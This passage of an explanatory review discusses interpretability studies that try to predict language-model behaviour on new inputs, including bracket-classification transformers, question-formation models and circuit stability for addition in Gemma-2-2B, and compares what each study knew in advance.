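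The near-perfect result for indirect objects may be less impressive. The variable in that task is the position of the right name, first or second. Huang and colleagues say its expected value can come from either the prompt or the model's answer. If it comes from the prompt, the researchers already know the right answer and could simply compare it with the model's.

A variable can also have a causal role without being useful for prediction. Some early-layer activations had strong effects when patched but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly.

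The method needs the model's activations on the new prompt, which is its main limitation for someone worried about unknown inputs. It can flag a suspicious answer as the model gives it, but it can't identify in advance which prompts will cause trouble. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets up a competition on this harder problem. Participants receive a model, an olympiad-level mathematics problem that the model solved, and a type of change to the problem. They have to predict from the model's internals whether it would also solve the altered versions. Two simple baselines were right 58% and 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The better baseline uses the model's confidence while it reasons and doesn't try to explain how the model solves the problem.

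### Predicting which rule a model has learned

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, used only familiar inputs to predict how models would behave on unseen ones. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of round brackets, using training data that fit two different rules. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j characters of a string of length n.

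- Equal count: o(n) = c(n).
- Nesting: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j.

Each training string either has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and nests them properly, like "(())", or does neither, like "((()". A model can therefore classify every training string correctly by counting brackets or by checking nesting. The new strings, such as "())(", have equal numbers of each bracket but are not properly nested, so a model accepts them if it is counting and rejects them if it is checking nesting.

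All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but they treated new ones differently. Many followed the counting rule, others came close to the nesting rule, and another 18 accepted any new string that began with an opening bracket. Those 18 can't have been using this shortcut on familiar strings, because it would misclassify half of the ones that satisfy neither rule. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is left over from early training and that the models suppress it only on familiar inputs. If so, it is a real case of a component that has no visible effect on the discovery set but controls behavior elsewhere.

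To predict which rule a model would follow, the researchers looked for attention heads that track violations of the nesting rule. The string "())(" violates the rule at the third character, where closing brackets outnumber opening ones. A head qualified if, on at least 80% of the relevant familiar strings, its attention from the end of the string cleanly separated the violations from the other positions. Among the models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on new strings. Of the models that followed the rule, 68% had such a head.

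Li and colleagues also tested predictions on held-out models. The AUC here is the probability that a model following the nesting rule ranks above one that doesn't.

| Basis for the prediction | Other models had the same training settings | No other model had the same training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that track violations | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
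| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When other models had the same number of layers and the same regularization, predictions that used only these settings were better than predictions that used the internals. The internals helped when the settings were unfamiliar, because predictions from the settings alone were then close to chance. The five statistics, such as the average position that the heads attend to, predicted behavior as well as the violation-tracking heads did, although computing them requires no knowledge of the nesting rule.

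### Do the predictive heads carry out the rule?

To test whether the models used these heads, Li and colleagues ablated them by spreading their attention evenly over all earlier tokens. Ablating one type of head made the models follow the nesting rule less, but ablating the other type made them follow it more. The second type had therefore been reducing how much the models followed the rule, even though its presence predicts that they will follow it. Li and colleagues conclude that a pattern can predict behavior without causing it.

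The evidence from the bracket models is weaker than it first appears, because the reversal occurs when Li and colleagues classify heads by their behavior on the new strings, while the predictions rely on heads classified on familiar strings. Ablating either type of head, as classified on familiar strings, tended to weaken the nesting rule. A quarter of the heads in the second type changed their attention pattern on the new strings, which may help explain the difference.

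Their second experiment, a cleaner test, used 79 language models trained to turn statements into questions. Both "move the first auxiliary verb to the front" and "move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front" fit the training data, but they produce different questions from "My dog who doesn't sing does dance." The researchers looked for attention heads that attend to the main clause's auxiliary verb in familiar sentences. Ablating these heads changed accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average.

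But the prediction was also weaker here. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% used the main-clause rule. Li and colleagues' figures imply that about 67% of all 79 models did, so knowing that a model has the head only slightly improves a prediction of which rule it uses. The head's absence was more informative, because only about 40% of the models without it used the rule. The ablation doesn't prove that the heads are unused, because other components might compensate, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small.

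These results still count against the strict claim that prediction requires knowledge of the causal mechanism. The five attention statistics predicted the rule for unseen models, though no one had shown what they do in the network. Li and colleagues compare this to genetics, where studies have linked red hair to painkiller tolerance without needing to show that one causes the other.

The researchers could find this correlation because they had hundreds of similar models, had tested all of them on the new inputs, and knew in advance which rules to look for. A developer with one large model has no comparable set of models from which to learn what a particular attention pattern usually means.

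Huang and colleagues' finding that causal variables predict best doesn't contradict this, because they predicted individual answers from one model. A variable that doesn't affect an answer is unlikely to reliably indicate that the answer is wrong. Li and colleagues compared separately trained models, and learning a rule could leave a model with traces that it doesn't need for applying the rule.

### Stable circuits and addition

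Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposes that a model generalizes better if it uses the same circuit for every version of a task. For each version, Sun scores every connection in the usual way, by the average change in performance after ablating it, but keeps all the scores instead of only the highest. Sun then ranks the connections by score within each version and calculates the correlation K between the rankings for each pair of versions. A model is ε-circuit stable if the average K across pairs is greater than ε for every way of dividing the task into versions that the researcher considers.

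Sun tested this on addition in Gemma-2-2B, using 64 versions of the task, one for each combination of lengths when both numbers have one to eight digits. With a cutoff of K = 0.6, the versions fell into about five groups. Sums with a longer first number were in a different group from sums with a longer second number, even though the order of the numbers doesn't affect the answer. The model was generally more accurate when the first number was longer, and in some cases swapping the two lengths changed accuracy by more than 20%.

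Sun measured circuits on all 64 versions, including the ones the model does badly on, and then compared them with the model's accuracy on the same versions, so the result is suggestive but isn't a forecast. The groups also depend heavily on the cutoff. At 0.4 there is only one group, and most of the splitting happens between 0.58 and 0.79. Within some groups, a smooth curve fit the decline in accuracy almost perfectly (R² above 0.99), but the curve has three adjustable constants and each fit covers only about eight versions.

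Stability isn't always desirable either. Sun found that the model phi-1.5 used different circuits for logical expressions with and without parentheses. In expressions containing only "not", parentheses never change the right answer, yet adding them lowered the model's performance by 40%. When an expression also contains "and", parentheses can change the answer, so Sun expects a good model to use different circuits. To interpret the stability score, a researcher must therefore know which versions of the task should require the same computation.

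### What each study knew in advance

The four studies differ a great deal in how much they had to predict.

| Study | Known before the prediction | What the researchers predicted | The new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues | A simplified version of the model's attention | The original model's next token | New bracket patterns, deeper nesting and other programming languages |
| Huang and colleagues | An account of the task, the location of its main variable and the model's activations on the new prompt | Whether one answer is right | The same task with different wording, symbols, languages or examples |
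| Li and colleagues | Attention on familiar inputs, two candidate rules and, for some predictors, the behavior of similar models | Which rule a model follows | Inputs on which the two rules disagree |
| Sun | Circuits for every version of the task | Differences in accuracy between versions | None, since the circuits came from the same versions |

Li and colleagues ran the most demanding of the successful tests, because their new strings were of a kind absent from training and they used no activations from those strings. But their models were tiny, and the choice was between only a few rules. Huang and colleagues used a much larger model and more realistic tasks, but their new prompts didn't change what the model had to do. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting failures to generalize as a significant challenge for interpretability.

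All four studies also predict the behavior of unmodified models. Someone who plans to edit or ablate a component needs to predict how the change will affect the model on new inputs. Correctly predicting the unmodified model's answers isn't enough for this, because other components may compensate for the change on some inputs and not on others.

Li and colleagues found that spreading the attention of every head evenly lowered accuracy on familiar bracket strings by only 0.6% on average, but often changed accuracy on the new strings substantially. The correlation between the two effects was just 0.24, though it could hardly have been high when the effects on familiar strings were so small. Anyone who had tried this ablation only on familiar strings would therefore have concluded that these attention patterns barely matter.
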